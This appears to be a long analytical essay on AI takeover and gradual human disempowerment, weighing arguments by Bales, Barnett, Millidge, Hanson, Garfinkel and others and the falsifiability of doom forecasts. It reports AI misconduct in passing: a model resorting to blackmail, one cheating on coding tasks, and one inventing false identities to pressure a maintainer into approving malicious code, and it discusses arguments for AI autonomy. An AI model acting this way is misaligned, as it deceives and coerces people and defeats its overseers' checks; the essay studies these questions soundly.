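So far the "human share" has meant the share of resources that serve human ends. Writers on disempowerment often mean something else, such as the share of decisions that humans make, which can fall almost to zero without reducing the share of resources that serve human ends. If AI agents made 99.9 percent of all investment decisions but faithfully followed their owners' wishes, humans would lose nothing they cared about. The critique on the Alignment Forum goes further and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likewise allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

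In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three losses that a single scale of control would combine. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they lack food, shelter or friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, but the terms also suit gradual change. Relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without much incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment involves both.

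Bales also shows why one kind of loss doesn't imply another. Gaining power *over* someone makes that person subject to it, but people can gain the power *to* do things without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while the patients become more capable too. So a growing economy of powerful AI systems doesn't by itself leave people less able to live well, though it may if the systems take resources that people need or change the world in ways that suit people less.

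Influence over civilisation is different, because two parties with conflicting plans can't both get their way. Humans lose each of these conflicts that AI systems settle in their own favour, so relative disempowerment could be serious even if material goods were plentiful. It is also a matter of degree, as Bales recognises in saying that humanity is disenfranchised "to the extent" that humans lack influence.

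### A blurred boundary with clear cases

Nobody has said how far human influence must fall to count as disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which this influence "becomes critically compromised" as an open question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and finds that even the narrower case of military AI lacks one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but offers no general cut-off.

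"Disempowerment" has no exact threshold, but it has clear enough cases that a writer can't use it to mean whatever they like. If humans permanently held 0.01 percent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would be poorer than today and would have missed all of the possible improvement, which is a catastrophe on both views of value. It would not be a catastrophe on either view if they held 80 percent and could vote to change how AI companies operate.

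Reasoning in small steps is a more tempting mistake. Someone might argue that a fall to 1 percent would be a catastrophe, that a single percentage point can't make the difference between catastrophe and safety, and that a fall to 2 percent, 3 percent and eventually 90 percent must therefore be a catastrophe too. This would dilute the concept thoroughly. But the same reasoning, starting from the harmless fall to 90 percent, would also show that humans could lose everything without a catastrophe. Because it supports both absurd conclusions, it gives no reason to accept either. Anyone who wants to call a fall to 30 percent a catastrophe needs an argument about what people have lost at 30 percent.

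Permanence also needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much agency people have now from their chance of keeping or restoring it, and counts disempowerment as existential only if it is both extensive and permanent. A society where humans hold 5 percent of the influence but could regain the rest within a decade hasn't suffered an existential catastrophe. If they still hold 40 percent but cannot stop a steady fall towards zero, their society may already be past the point of no return, even though its citizens would have good reason to feel they still had a say.

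## Whether a loss of relative influence is ordinary

Someone could accept that AI will shrink the human share of influence and still see nothing unusual in it. Their argument would go like this:

1. Groups and generations regularly lose relative influence.
2. This is not usually a catastrophe.
3. AI would bring more of the same.
4. So nobody should call a loss of relative influence to AI a catastrophe.

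Groups clearly do lose influence to one another. Landowners lost it to industrialists, and every generation loses it to the next. It is less clear that such losses usually do little harm. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that the long-run benefits of technology can hide immense harms that last for generations, and takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its main examples. Even if most losses of influence do little harm, a particular one could still be disastrous. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether losing influence to AI would resemble the harmless cases.

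### Aristocrats and industrialists

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett gives the fullest version of the objection in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. He distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority may fall to a very low level, but humans and AIs coexist and both benefit. Barnett compares humans in this position to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, whose class declined. Some of them invested in industry and made a lot of money. Many who didn't still lived as well as before, or better, because most of the new wealth came from new production and not at their expense.

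Barnett borrowed the comparison from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who used it partly as a warning. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge asks why the aristocrats lost their dominance when they had started with most of the capital and control of the government. Capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms they didn't own. They also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they couldn't set a rent that captured all the profit. Those who did buy shares knew much less about the business than its managers, who made the decisions.

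Even a small leak of value to newcomers adds up. If newcomers keep a fraction $\ell$ of the value in each economic generation, the original owners' share after $n$ generations is

$$(1-\ell)^n.$$

With a leak of 1 percent, they still have half after 69 generations. With a leak of 50 percent, which Millidge thinks is closer to the rate in today's economy, they have less than 1 percent after seven.

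Millidge nevertheless agrees with Barnett that humans might live very well as their share shrinks. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago. But Millidge wants humans to keep their monopoly on long-term planning for as long as they can, while Barnett sees little reason to hold on to it.

The historical record is more mixed than the analogy suggests. One of Millidge's readers remarked that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, few of whose descendants now live off their land, and revolutions overthrew the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin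 recorded in August 2025 that English aristocrats, as far as he understood, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. None of them gives figures for the typical aristocrat, which the analogy needs.

Barnett can exclude cases like the guillotine because he is defending only peaceful disempowerment. He also wouldn't call a transition peaceful if AIs stole all of humanity's wealth or heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive. His category leaves out any loss of influence that ends this badly, so the losses that remain look fairly harmless. The category is useful, but we can't use it to estimate how often a loss that begins peacefully will stay peaceful.

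Barnett also fairly criticized a paper from the other side, Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), for using "disempowerment" ambiguously. The word could mean that humans receive less than 1 percent of world income but live well, or that AIs keep them permanently poor and oppressed, so a writer could argue for the mild outcome and then treat it as the terrible one. Dung replied that he had meant oppression or extinction, and conceded that he could have said so more clearly.

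### People whom nobody needs

Several replies dispute the claim that losing influence to AI would be like past losses of influence. When groups lost influence in the past, their societies still depended on human labour. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to lose the ability to rebel as well.

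This reply doesn't quite fit the aristocrats. Hardly anyone needed them by 1900, and many of them did fine, but they could still get jobs. One response to *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, written for the *Gradual Disempowerment* team, argues that people who lose their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions might. If AI does all paid work better and more cheaply, everyone is in the pensioner's position.

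Another difference is more favourable to humans. A reader of Barnett's essay pointed out that workers and industrialists gained on the aristocrats by earning money, whereas AIs on subsistence wages would have nothing to save and humans would start with all the wealth. Barnett answered that freed slaves also started with almost nothing and had to earn a living. He expects AIs to earn more than subsistence at first, while they are scarce, and perhaps for longer if regulation limits their numbers.

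If the reader is right, the aristocratic analogy fails because humans might never lose their share. It also fails if AIs faithfully serve their owners. One commenter on Millidge's essay compared that case to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also had that percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. So the analogy works best if AIs pursue their own goals and can save what they earn. In that case, humans also have the most reason to wonder how long the AIs would respect their property.

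### Whether property would protect them

Barnett relies on the law to protect those who lose relative influence. He notes that any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but most people don't worry that everyone else will rob them. Retirees live comfortably off their assets without working. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposes giving AIs legal freedoms too, so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people.

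The writer Guive Assadi argues that AIs might go on respecting human property. On a 2026 episode of AXRP, he asked why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. He thinks they don't because everyone else would then fear being next and stop investing. When the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent, though Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time.

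The host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans do useful work. He argued that AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, and useful AIs would then have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that better models will eventually make any AI obsolete, so an AI that helps establish a norm that the strong may rob the useless will one day be a victim of it.

This is a good argument, but in *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi says it works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another arrangement, such as property rights for AIs alone. It fails if one AI surpasses everyone else, because nobody would be left to draw the lesson. It is also weaker if AIs can keep upgrading themselves and never expect to become obsolete.

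Some historical evidence supports this view. Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule, losing them only in 1948. He thinks a large gap in ability matters less when both sides already belong to the same property system, as an ice cream seller and Amazon do. The Aboriginal Tasmanians, who had been cut off from the mainland for about 12,000 years, lost everything to British settlers with whom they shared no such system.

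The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. Encouraged by Thomas Jefferson, they adopted modern farming and an American-style government, and for a while the policy worked. But settlers moved onto their land, and Andrew Jackson's government then took it. Assadi calls this irrational because it taught tribes further west never to trust the United States. He may be right, but that didn't prevent the Cherokee from losing their land. Filan also suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of trying something similar, and that one theft might make the next more likely. If 200 AIs each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Assadi hopes the other AIs would police any that tried.

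Even if nobody steals anything, humans may earn less on their capital than AIs do. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all capital and earn 5 percent a year, while AIs start with the rest and earn 10 percent, and everyone reinvests everything. The AIs own half after about 99 years. Human wealth has by then grown about 125-fold, so humans would be comfortable despite their smaller share, unless something they need, such as land, had grown scarce. And if AIs invest on people's behalf, as Tom Davidson expects in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the gap in returns needn't arise.

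Property also doesn't help people who have none. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho warn that people who enter the transition with little savings might not be able to support themselves afterwards.

Another reason for Barnett's optimism is that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade. In the discussion of Dung's paper, he based this argument on standard economic models of war, which don't require the two sides to share any values. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that economists still don't agree on why wars happen, and he described a simple way one could start. Suppose the AIs think they have a 99 percent chance of winning and humans think their own chance is 50 percent. If each side demands resources in proportion to its expected chance of winning, their demands total 149 percent of what exists, and no bargain can satisfy both.

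### Descendants who were never going to agree

The economist Robin Hanson defends a version of the objection that concerns generations rather than classes. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that people wrongly picture future AIs as an invading alien civilisation. For at least ten thousand years, he says, humans have passed on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture rather than DNA. In his view, people are now giving AIs the same inheritance, including laughter, friendship, law and liberty, so AIs will literally be our descendants.

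Hanson compares the fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth because people living in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them. He thinks it is a mistake to take sides in a rivalry before one of the sides exists. He adds that natural selection favours those who favour their descendants, however strange those descendants are. That may be true, but what natural selection favours is a poor guide to what anyone should value.

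Hanson's more serious argument is that our human descendants could be as "unaligned" as any machine. Human culture is very flexible, and it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Even without AI, then, people alive today might end up sharing the world with more powerful descendants whose values they dislike.

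Joseph Carlsmith has answered both halves of Hanson's argument. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs with humanlike values, and assumes that the law would still restrain AIs once they held most of the force. He finds the half about humans more interesting, and is willing to suppose that human values would drift until our descendants' world was worthless by our standards, even once we fully understood it. He argues that this would give people who care about the future a second problem, and perhaps a reason to seek more influence over it, but no reason to relax about AI.

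Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Creatures who loved suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. It makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve if they understood us. Perhaps Aristotle, after hearing the arguments, would agree that slavery is wrong. If so, locking in slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't use this answer, because he denies that reasoning was the main cause of the change in values.

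Carlsmith shares Hanson's discomfort with dictating the values of future people. Trying to prevent only the worst outcomes and leaving room for moral progress can reduce this discomfort but not eliminate it.

Hanson is right that nobody should compare a future with AI to one in which human values stay as they are. If cultural drift alone would destroy 60 percent of the future's value, and AI would bring the loss to 90 percent, then AI is responsible for only 30 points of the catastrophe. The total loss is still 90 percent.

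### Whether anyone has ever had control

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, in a short post on the EA Forum, questions whether there is any control to lose. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would arise or that slavery would become common. The transition to the modern world wasn't really anyone's choice either. As long as competition is strong, or societies drift at random, no generation gets to choose the future. He finds it unclear, then, what people mean when they worry about "losing control of our future", and suggests three more precise worries:

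- Even the most powerful humans may have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating and then locking some things in, and may miss it.

Garfinkel illustrates the worry about individual influence with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. These people may have only slightly less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less control over their own lives.

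The missed opportunity comes closest to what writers on existential risk mean by lost potential. One reply to Garfinkel was that humanity may lose the potential to control its future even if it has never had actual control. Ord's comparison with an uneducated child is similar, because the child loses a life it never had. Another reply was that if AI will take control of the future one way or another, the transition is humanity's first and last chance to shape it. This claim is stronger and so less likely to be true, but much more would be at stake if it were.

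However, as Garfinkel acknowledges in a footnote, a missed chance is a loss only if the generation that takes control would choose a better future than the one that would otherwise arrive. The 1930s, for example, would have been a poor time to lock anything in.

He also separates two questions that the phrase "losing control" conflates: whether future people will have less freedom to choose than earlier generations did, and whether the result will be worse. He thinks the outcome of AI could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers, partly because human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and AIs needn't share those biases. His argument is therefore a good reason to describe the danger more carefully, but he doesn't offer it as a reason to think the danger is small. He adds that any of his three worries could come true even if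 AIs did roughly what their users wanted, because the failure might be political, as when governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan.

### Fixing problems as they arise

If losing influence to AI is an ordinary problem, people can presumably notice what has gone wrong and correct it, as they do with other problems. Davidson takes roughly this view in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He would welcome handing decisions to aligned AI, and compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

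He also thinks that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. An AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond, and someone powerful would be resisting every countermeasure. A gradual process would be visible as it happened, and people would understand it better than they do now. They would also have capable AI to help them and, if everyone faced ruin, they would all have a strong incentive to act. Jedlička's description of historical resistance to new technologies gives this some support.

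*Gradual Disempowerment* responds with the example of the British monarchy. A succession of organisations has collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. He has lost both powers but keeps formal authority, and the revenue service still bears his title.

A commenter objected that the British monarchy did not lose its power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne. After the French beheaded Louis XVI as well, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers without a fight. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover, which some countries suffer and the rest avoid by surrendering. That seems right as history, but it doesn't help Davidson's case, because Charles I saw that he was losing power and raised an army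 to stop it, but was defeated.

Another reply describes leaders who see the problem and accept it. They might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleases. Leaders who refused such bargains would fall behind those who took them. Davidson answered that this requires misaligned AI, since a leader could otherwise hand power to an AI that represented their interests. The critic insisted that it doesn't, because people already sacrifice the long term when competition is fierce enough.

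Whether it is safe to wait depends on timing. Suppose people would recognise the problem after ten years and then need five years to fix it. They can safely wait if they keep the ability to act for thirty years, but if they lose it after twelve, they have to start before they are sure there is a problem. Davidson has shown that a gradual process gives more warning than a coup, but it may also reduce people's ability to respond.

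### Five possible dividing lines

If some losses of influence are ordinary and others are catastrophic, some feature should separate them. The table compares four groups that have lost influence on five candidate features. The entries are rough because every group contains exceptions.

| | Aristocrats after a peaceful transition | Colonised peoples | Retirees | Parents of grown children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
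| Could they regain their influence? | Rarely | Some did, often after generations | Rarely | No |
| Who gained it? | Other people in their own society | Foreign people | Younger workers | Their children |
| Did they depend on others' goodwill? | Partly | Heavily | Partly | Increasingly, as they aged |
| Were they worse off in absolute terms? | Often not | Often terribly | Usually not | Usually not |
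| Did they consent? | Mostly not | No | Often | Largely |

Absolute welfare separates the cases best. Colonisation is the only one of the four that most people would call a catastrophe, and the only one that often left people destitute, enslaved or dead. Bales would call this incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a good life. If it happened permanently to nearly everyone, it would be a catastrophe on almost any moral view, regardless of how that view values the AIs. But the criterion is too narrow to use alone, because by Ord's standard people could live in comfort and still have lost most of humanity's potential.

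Irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish a catastrophic loss of influence from an ordinary one. Retirees seldom go back to running things and nobody expects the dukes to regain power, yet India regained its independence after foreign rule that did enormous harm. Under one of Barnett's *Quick takes* in 2024, a commenter argued for delaying AI because its effects would probably be irreversible. Barnett replied that all large changes are hard to reverse, and that the same reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Someone else answered that caution might have been right at the time, even though things turned out well. Barnett is right that an objection based on permanence alone would apply to too many changes. Permanence matters when the outcome is terrible, or when people also lose the ability to correct later mistakes. Industrial societies kept that ability, and used it to limit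 working hours and clean up their rivers.

The point about dependence on goodwill also needs qualifying. Retirees depend on others, but they can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Colonised peoples usually had no such protection. They depended on others who had little reason to care about them and whom they couldn't hold to a promise. Humans could be in the same position even in a rich AI economy. Bales discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party can dominate another just by being able to control it, whether or not it ever does. Bales also notes that AI systems might build institutions to limit their own power over humans, which would make the dependence less dangerous.

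This line holds whether or not AIs are conscious, because people would be equally exposed to their power either way. However, it identifies a danger, not necessarily a catastrophe, since a society at the mercy of AIs may go unharmed for a million years. Its position would be as bad as extinction only if freedom from domination were most of what makes life worthwhile, which few people believe.

Consent explains some ordinary losses of influence, but not all of them. Bales borrows the political theorist Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who tells the players what to do, but with their agreement and for their benefit. The coach has power over them without disempowering them. Parents, too, mostly choose to have children who will outlive and overrule them. But aristocrats mostly didn't consent to losing their privileges, and hardly anyone now thinks they should have had a veto, because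 their tenants had interests too. Humans who refuse to share power with AIs resemble the aristocrats if AIs have interests that deserve similar weight. Otherwise, humans are more like the colonised peoples, with less reason to give anything up. Consent also doesn't change how much people lose, since they could knowingly vote for a policy that ruins their descendants.

The clearest difference between AI and the four historical cases is that all humans might lose influence to AI, whereas in the historical cases the influence passed to other humans. Whether this makes the loss worse depends on whether AIs count as worthy successors, which Barnett and his critics disagree about.

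Barnett makes a serious case for counting them. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he asks why people accept that a child may grow up and become powerful but refuse the same freedom to a sophisticated AI. He expects advanced AIs to have rich preferences, and probably consciousness. He also imagines parents who create genetically engineered children to serve them and forcibly rewrite the children's minds if they develop wishes of their own. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks the usual goal of AI alignment is uncomfortably similar. He admits that people know far more about how children turn out than about how AIs will, and that this justifies giving AIs freedom cautiously and in stages.

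*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that whether a loss of influence counts as existential depends partly on whose interests are represented. It depends almost entirely on this in a world where humans are prosperous but have no say and trillions of AIs flourish. Someone who gives the AIs full moral weight could regard this world as a success, while someone who counts only human purposes could regard it as the loss of almost everything.

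Duvenaud suggests a way to act without settling the matter. If present-day humans keep control and flourish, they can still decide later that a civilisation of AIs would be wonderful, and create one. If they lose control first, they can't undo it. This is a good argument for delay as long as waiting does little harm. Barnett doubts that humans deserve so much trust, given what they do to animals in factory farms. And if some AIs already have lives of their own by then, they will suffer much of the harm from the delay.

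## Whether the wider framings are harder to falsify

A plan to keep control now and decide about AI successors later works only if people can tell whether they are losing control. Some critics doubt that the wider accounts of AI catastrophe would help them tell, partly because ruling out one route to catastrophe doesn't refute a theory that proposes several.

People who call a claim unfalsifiable may mean that it rules out no observation, that it has no deadline, or that its defenders revise it after each failure. "AI will change society in ways that some people regret" rules out nothing, because no possible future would contradict it. "Humanity will eventually lose control to AI" rules out a future in which people keep control forever, but without a deadline, there is no date at which anyone could confirm that the claim was false. When a forecaster predicts disaster by 2025, then by 2030,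 then by 2035, each prediction is falsifiable, and the complaint is about how the forecaster responds to failure.

These faults need different remedies. A claim compatible with every outcome needs more content, and one without a deadline needs a date, or at least a yearly probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a theory is true, and the theory gives a takeover a 20 percent chance each year. After five years without a takeover, their confidence in the theory should have fallen to about 25 percent, although no deadline has passed. Constant revision is harder to remedy, because changing one's mind is often the right response to evidence. The best protection is a written record of what people expected beforehand.

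### The charge against sudden takeover

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the fullest recent version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and wrote the essay in reply to people who say their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the answer, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

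Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like present methods will acquire alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. This is a sudden takeover of the kind Bostrom described, so the charge of unfalsifiability is not limited to the wider framings.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and call one that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, including an AI that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all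 distinctly human, so these examples fit a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's motives, since companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The suspicion could be right, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave, yet have always maintained that their theory was compatible with each new finding.

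Critics of the essay answered that no present AI could take over the world or survive without people, so even an AI that wanted to take over would have no reason to try. This reply is coherent, but it implies that years of good behaviour by weak systems can't settle the question. The cookie analogy is also limited, since people trust a colleague partly because they know a lot about how colleagues usually behave once they have power over others, and nobody knows this about superintelligent AI.

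The essay predicts a long middle stage in which AIs are as hard to shut off as Microsoft but no more able to conquer the world, and in which people notice and fix problems. Serious misbehaviour that recurred in model after model would count against this prediction. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which found no evidence of real-world harm. One side can call the incident a very human fraud that engineers will correct, and the other can call it a sign of worse to come. It would be better evidence if both sides had said in advance how often they expected such incidents.

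Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users and gaming tests. By that standard, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is more plausible than sudden takeover because it starts from harms that already exist, although its final stage, a collapse from which nobody recovers, has no precedent either.

### Falsifiable compared with what

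Kokotajlo has rejected this kind of complaint in online discussions. He sees falsifiability as a relation between two theories, with each falsifiable relative to the other if people expect to find evidence that would favour one of them. His example is a popular cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone who warns that the dog will burn to death also predicts that the fire will grow and the room will get hotter. Those predictions can test the warning against the view that the fire will go out. They can't test it against a theory in which the fire grows but somehow spares the dog, and Kokotajlo argues that this counts equally against both theories.

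He thinks the debate over AI has gone the same way. People who feared AI predicted powerful, general, agent-like systems when most others did not. As such systems began to look likely, many of the others accepted this part of the forecast, kept their conclusion that all would be well, and then called the pessimistic conclusion unfalsifiable.

His critics deny that the relation is always symmetrical. If one theory implies that the sky is green, another that it isn't, and a third that it could be either, looking at the sky will refute one of the first two but can never refute the third. The critics also argue that a theory precise enough to put the probability of doom at 99 percent should be precise enough to predict something unusual before the end. People would likewise expect an astronomer who predicted an asteroid strike to say where in the sky to look before moving everyone into bunkers.

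Successful predictions can also be less impressive than they look. One critic found predictions in a 2007 essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, that an AI could earn money and could be charismatic. Both have held up. But a dull chatbot would not have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic, because a more charming one might always come later.

Kokotajlo replies that the strict definition of falsifiability excludes too much. Mainstream theories of cosmology allow a minute chance of almost any observation, so no observation could strictly contradict them. Scientists still abandon such theories when enough evidence builds up against them, and he sees no reason to treat claims about AI differently.

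Kokotajlo is right that evidence can only favour one theory over another, and that pessimists shouldn't be held to a standard that optimists don't meet. The critics are right that a vague theory deserves less credit when an event it allowed for happens. For example, if an event had a 90 percent chance under one theory and a 45 percent chance under another, seeing it happen doubles the odds of the first theory relative to the second.

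Kokotajlo's relational view is useful for the wider framings because they have two quite different rivals. The first is that AI will be an ordinary technology and people will keep doing most of the work. Gradual disempowerment is easy to distinguish from this view because it predicts that people will lose their jobs and bargaining power. The second is that AI will do nearly everything but people will stay in charge as owners and voters. Gradual disempowerment and this second view could predict much the same economy for decades.

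A claim that is hard to check is most suspicious when people are nearly certain of it. The wider framings do fairly well by this standard. Kasirzadeh argues only that accumulative risk is no less plausible than decisive risk, and Kulveit and colleagues leave the crucial thresholds open.

### What a wider claim absorbs

A numerical example shows how much harder it is to refute a claim that covers several kinds of disaster. Suppose a forecaster initially gives sudden takeover by one AI project a probability of 10 percent, slow catastrophe 10 percent, and neither 80 percent. Several years of even progress follow, in which no project pulls away from the rest. The forecaster thinks this had a 30 percent chance of happening if a sudden takeover is on the way, 90 percent if a slow catastrophe is, and 80 percent if neither is. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each hypothesis $H$ in the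 light of the evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}.$$

The denominator is $0.03 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.76$.

| | Before | Chance of even progress | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Slow catastrophe | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| Neither | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Either catastrophe | 20% | 60% | 16% |

The evidence cuts the probability of a sudden takeover by more than half, but lowers the probability of "either catastrophe" only from 20 to about 16 percent. Someone who had spent those years warning about AI catastrophe in general could correctly say that events had barely changed their view, while a critic could just as correctly say that their main scenario had become much less likely.

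Evidence can still count against the wider claim. Suppose AI then takes over most office work, but for ten years people keep their incomes, win elections against AI companies and reverse policies they dislike. If this had a 20 percent chance under the slow hypothesis, 50 percent under the sudden one and 80 percent if neither is true, the probability of either catastrophe drops to about 6 percent. Refuting the wider claim takes two kinds of evidence, one against each route.

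The example is fair because the forecaster included slow catastrophe from the start, which many people didn't do. Someone might have begun with 20 percent on sudden takeover without ever considering a slow catastrophe. If AI progress then turns out to be even, their estimate should fall to about 9 percent. If they later discover the literature on gradual disempowerment and return to 20 percent because "the danger has only changed shape", they look like a doomsday forecaster who keeps postponing the date.

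They may still be right to raise their estimate, since a newly noticed danger was there all along. The honest way to do this is to revise their starting estimate. If they decide that slow catastrophe deserved 10 percent from the outset, in addition to the 20 percent for sudden takeover, their starting total should have been 30 percent, and the same evidence lowers it to about 21 percent. The result is slightly above their original estimate, but it still treats the years of even progress as evidence against catastrophe.

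### Fears that outlast the evidence

Garfinkel gives another reason to be careful with dangers that are hard to test. He has noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. When someone first describes a new threat to humanity, it may be reasonable to give it roughly a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster by default. If so, there is about a 90 percent chance that understanding the threat clearly would make people less worried. People usually become less worried about the threats they come to understand, and they go on worrying about the rest.

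Climate researchers have fairly reliable models and can study how past temperature changes affected people and other species, while researchers studying misaligned AI have loose analogies, ambiguous concepts and observations of current systems that may differ greatly from later ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord described the case for existential risk from AI as the most speculative case for any major risk in the book.

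Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. If a sealed box has a one-in-ten chance of containing a bomb, people should keep treating it as a one-in-ten danger until they can open it, even though they will probably find no bomb. His argument does explain why opinions about AI differ so much. When evidence is weak, people stay close to their initial estimates. Some start with a probability of catastrophe near 50 percent and ask for evidence that AI is safe, while others, including Garfinkel, start low and need an argument to raise their estimate.

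The wider framings are hard to test because nobody has measured the links between, say, falling wages and unresponsive governments as carefully as physicists have measured the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. Slowness alone does not explain the difficulty, since climate change is also slow and is among the easiest of these dangers to analyse.

A blunter version of this doubt is that AI safety advocates have repeatedly raised false alarms. The investor Sarah Guo has remarked that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that the public is starting to discount warnings about AI because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended.

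The historical comparison is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead wires after a lineman died on them in public. These were fears of local harm, and there is little sign that any expert expected trains or electricity to kill everyone. When some people feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists agreed almost unanimously that it wouldn't, but AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

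The complaint about failed predictions is better, but it often confuses a prediction with a precaution. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit group, proposed strict rules for AI models trained with as few as $10^{23}$ computing operations, a level that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. The threshold now looks far too low, but proposing a precaution is not the same as predicting a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton did predict in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five to twenty years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give a date, so his critics cannot show that he was wrong.

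One defender of the AI safety movement has accepted that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. The fable suits a sudden takeover better than a slow one, because the villagers could see straight away that there was no wolf. A gradual loss of influence would be more like a flock that shrinks by 2 percent a year. A hundred sheep would be down to about 82 after a decade, so anyone could check the warning by counting them.

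A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Computer systems mostly kept working on 1 January 2000 because programmers had spent years correcting how those systems stored dates. Claims about AI therefore need to include an assumption about how people will respond to the danger. For example, "Human influence will fall if governments don't intervene" is compatible with a future in which governments intervene and human influence doesn't fall.

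### What to look for before a disaster

The framings differ in what they predict for the years before anything terrible happens.

| Framing | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | One project's lead grows faster than its rivals can close it | Leaders keep changing places, and rivals match each advance before anyone can exploit it |
| Point of no return | Governments and outside experts find it harder to inspect, stop or reverse AI systems | Governments repeatedly stop or reverse deployments, including profitable ones |
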